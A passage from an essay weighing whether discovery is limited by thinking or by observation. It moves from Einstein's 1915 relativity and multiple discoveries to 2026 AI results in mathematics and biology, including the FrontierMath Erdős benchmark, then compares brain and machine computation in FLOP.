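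Einstein gave up on the 1913 theory in the autumn of 1915. He presented four papers that November. The first two still had the wrong equations, the third explained all 43 arcseconds, and the fourth had the equations physicists use today.

This history partly supports Yudkowsky. Einstein's worst mistakes were errors of reasoning, which a better thinker could have avoided in 1912 without any new observations. The evidence he relied on would also have fit on a postcard. But his reasoning was compatible with more than one theory. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory of gravity that was consistent and also made the two kinds of mass equal. It predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift in the wrong direction and that gravity would not bend light, but only astronomical observations could show that these were errors.

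The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had found the problem with Mercury's orbit in 1859, from observations going back to 1697. In 1846 he had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on their first night of looking. For Mercury he again proposed an unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, and astronomers could only learn which planet was real by looking for it.

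### Discoveries that several people made at once

John Couch Adams, in England, had also predicted Neptune, using a calculation similar to Le Verrier's and the same observations. Cases like this suggest that a discovery depends more on the necessary knowledge being available than on one exceptional thinker.

Ogburn and Thomas concluded in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Their evidence was 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Their search covered the years 1420 to 1901, according to Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*. Familiar examples of such discoveries include calculus, natural selection and the telephone (Clancy, *How common is independent discovery?*). The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to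 the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the idea was firmly established in sociology by the 1960s. He added the condition that a good number of researchers must also be paying attention to the problem.

A list of successes like this can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. The entries also depend on what counts as the same invention. Ogburn and Thomas name five people with claims to have invented the steamboat, but those people built quite different boats.

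Even a complete list of discoveries made independently by more than one person wouldn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples would have no hand on them, 368 would have one and 264 would have two or more. The 264 apples are like the discoveries on Ogburn and Thomas's list, but the 368 untouched apples are like discoveries that nobody made.

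The list better supports a weaker claim, that many discoveries were within reach of several people at the time. If so, the last step often takes no more than a few years of one able person's thinking, and most of the work went into the observations and methods those people shared. General relativity may be a partial exception. The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations in November 1915, but only after Einstein had lectured to Hilbert's department about the problem that summer.

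### Where the answers are checked

Le Verrier calculated where Neptune should be, but somebody had to look through a telescope to confirm it. In some fields, a machine can check its own answers, so it can replace almost all outside experience with computation.

Go is the clearest case. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. The rules determine who has won, so it could learn how good its moves were from the results of its games, using nothing but computation. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

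DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, couldn't learn this way because a computer can't quickly and reliably check whether a predicted shape is right. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured since the 1970s, mostly by growing crystals of a protein and firing X-rays at them. At a common estimate of about $100,000 each, those measurements cost $17 billion. Because scientists had already done this work, training the network needed little computation. It took 128 processor cores about eleven days, or at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 needed.

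Materials science also depends on experiments. In 2023 DeepMind used its GNoME system to propose 2.2 million new crystals, and estimated that 380,000 of them would be stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of them by then. Proposing another million would take only computation, but somebody would still have to make and measure each one before an engineer could rely on it.

In mathematics, a computer can now check a proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from the ones before it. Mathematics is close to Go in this respect, and it is where AI systems have made most of their discoveries so far.

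### What does a theorem cost now?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* says the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. The model combined things people already knew. It was responding to what Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls a straightforward query to a chatbot.

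In August OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least ten years. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thought the result fantastic for $2,000 but pointed out that there were other costs to count. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. The mathematician Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI results in general that year. Ogburn and Thomas's list has no count of failures either.

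In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test to provide that count. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems, and Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help. They had to write their proofs in Lean.

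OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The whole run cost about $20,000, so each solution cost about $10,000 including the failures. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then made further attempts with larger budgets. These brought Astra's total to five problems for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

Spending more didn't produce solutions at a steady rate. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, once for only $47. It solved two others in one attempt out of three, and solved none of 56 remaining problems in 172 attempts. One of the five problems it solved was a conjecture Erdős first posed in 1931. Astra disproved it twice, for $405 and $1,384, apparently with essentially the same argument.

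These prices may overstate what the mathematics costs, because the model also has to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance problem, where an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because the standard library lacked a result that the paper could simply cite. Models also get no credit on the test for asking a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.

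By 29 October, people and machines had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computation it used per success.

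About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The first errors were found quickly, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One paper had a sign error that also affected two others, and OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Even in mathematics, then, checking a result takes little work only if somebody has formalised it.

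### Millennium problems and borrowed ideas

OpenAI has also announced results on two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents. If they all worked for the full 88 hours, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

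Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem with OpenAI's coding tool. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying they had put all their drafts into the tool. He doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and says he isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge group later found that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match its written proof, though the group's leader thinks the code probably solves the problem.

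The second problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined, which is about half of what the prize requires. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked what the Lean code proved and accepted the proof on 10 November. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

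Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and frequent critic of hype in his field, disputes even the half. The official statement explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI doesn't have, he points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He and the committee disagree mostly about what the proof is worth rather than whether the code runs.

If Witten is right about Balaban, the work needed more thinking time, which computation could supply. He expects the other half of the problem to be much harder because nobody has left a comparable method to build on. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the South African physicist Vishnu Jejjala contrasts the Yang-Mills problem with quantum gravity, the theory that would unite Einstein's gravity with quantum mechanics. People had already written down what to prove about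 Yang-Mills, and a computer could check the answer line by line. But nobody agrees on the right principles for quantum gravity, and the decisive experiments are far beyond today's equipment.

### The disputed enzyme

Biology provided a test on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a repeating pattern in the viruses' genes. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

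About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They selected 3,500 enzymes from a much larger collection and narrowed them down to 20, and one agent noticed the pattern. Anthropic says an experienced scientist could need weeks or months for such an analysis. The agents processed 210 million tokens, according to 24tv.ua's *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR*.

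A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had made the key finding more than a year earlier but hadn't published it. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that the group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared its main findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

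If Anthropic is right, AI agents found in 21 hours what a human group had also found independently, as in the other double discoveries. But that figure excludes much of the thinking behind the discovery if Mestre's suspicion is correct. Either way, the agents searched DNA sequences from samples that people had collected in oceans, soil and other habitats.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. To find out, biologists have to put it into living cells and wait. A thousand times as many agents could have finished the search in a minute or two, but they wouldn't make the cells grow faster.

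### How much computation is in a discovery?

The work of human researchers can be put on the same scale as these machine results by treating each researcher as a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s:

- 10^15 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^22 FLOP per researcher-year
- 3 × 10^22 FLOP × 1,000 researcher-years = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A result that took 1,000 researcher-years therefore used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of brain computation, or a tenth of that by Byrnes's lower estimate.

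The figures for machines involve some guesswork. A data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's estimate for the brain, rented for around $2.50 an hour in 2025. At that price, the $10,000 to $44,000 that each Erdős solution cost would rent one chip for half a year to two years. This probably overestimates the computation used, because OpenAI's prices cover more than the chips, and chips rarely run at full speed. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if Claude uses 10^12 FLOP per token, the enzyme search took 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

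| Work | FLOP | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's enzyme search | 2 × 10^20 | 0.007 (two or three days) |
| Training AlphaFold 2 | up to 7 × 10^21 | 0.2 |
| One Erdős solution, including failed attempts | 1.4 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^22 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Einstein, 1907 to 1915 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 8 |
| A result that took 1,000 researcher-years | 3 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 17,000 |

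By this count, Einstein's brain used slightly less computation to develop general relativity than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But the count includes every second of those eight years, during which he also slept, taught, moved cities four times and worked on quantum theory. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year spends less than a quarter of the year on research.

Counting other omitted items would raise the total. Researchers have to grow up and learn their field first. If 1,000 researcher-years means about 33 people working for 30 years each, the first 32 years of their lives add 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and roughly double the total. The machine rows similarly leave out the compute used to train Astra and Claude, although developers can spread that over everything else the models do. The estimate also leaves out other people's failed attempts at the same problem and everything those people published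 that the successful group could build on.

The largest omission is the experimental work behind AlphaFold 2's training data, which doesn't belong on a scale of computation at all. At $100,000 each, the 170,000 protein structures it learned from each cost roughly as much as employing a researcher for a year. Converting those 170,000 researcher-years into computation gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 700,000 times what the training took. But performing that much computation wouldn't necessarily produce the structures. The crystallographers spent much of their time trying to grow crystals, and they contributed a record of how real proteins fold.
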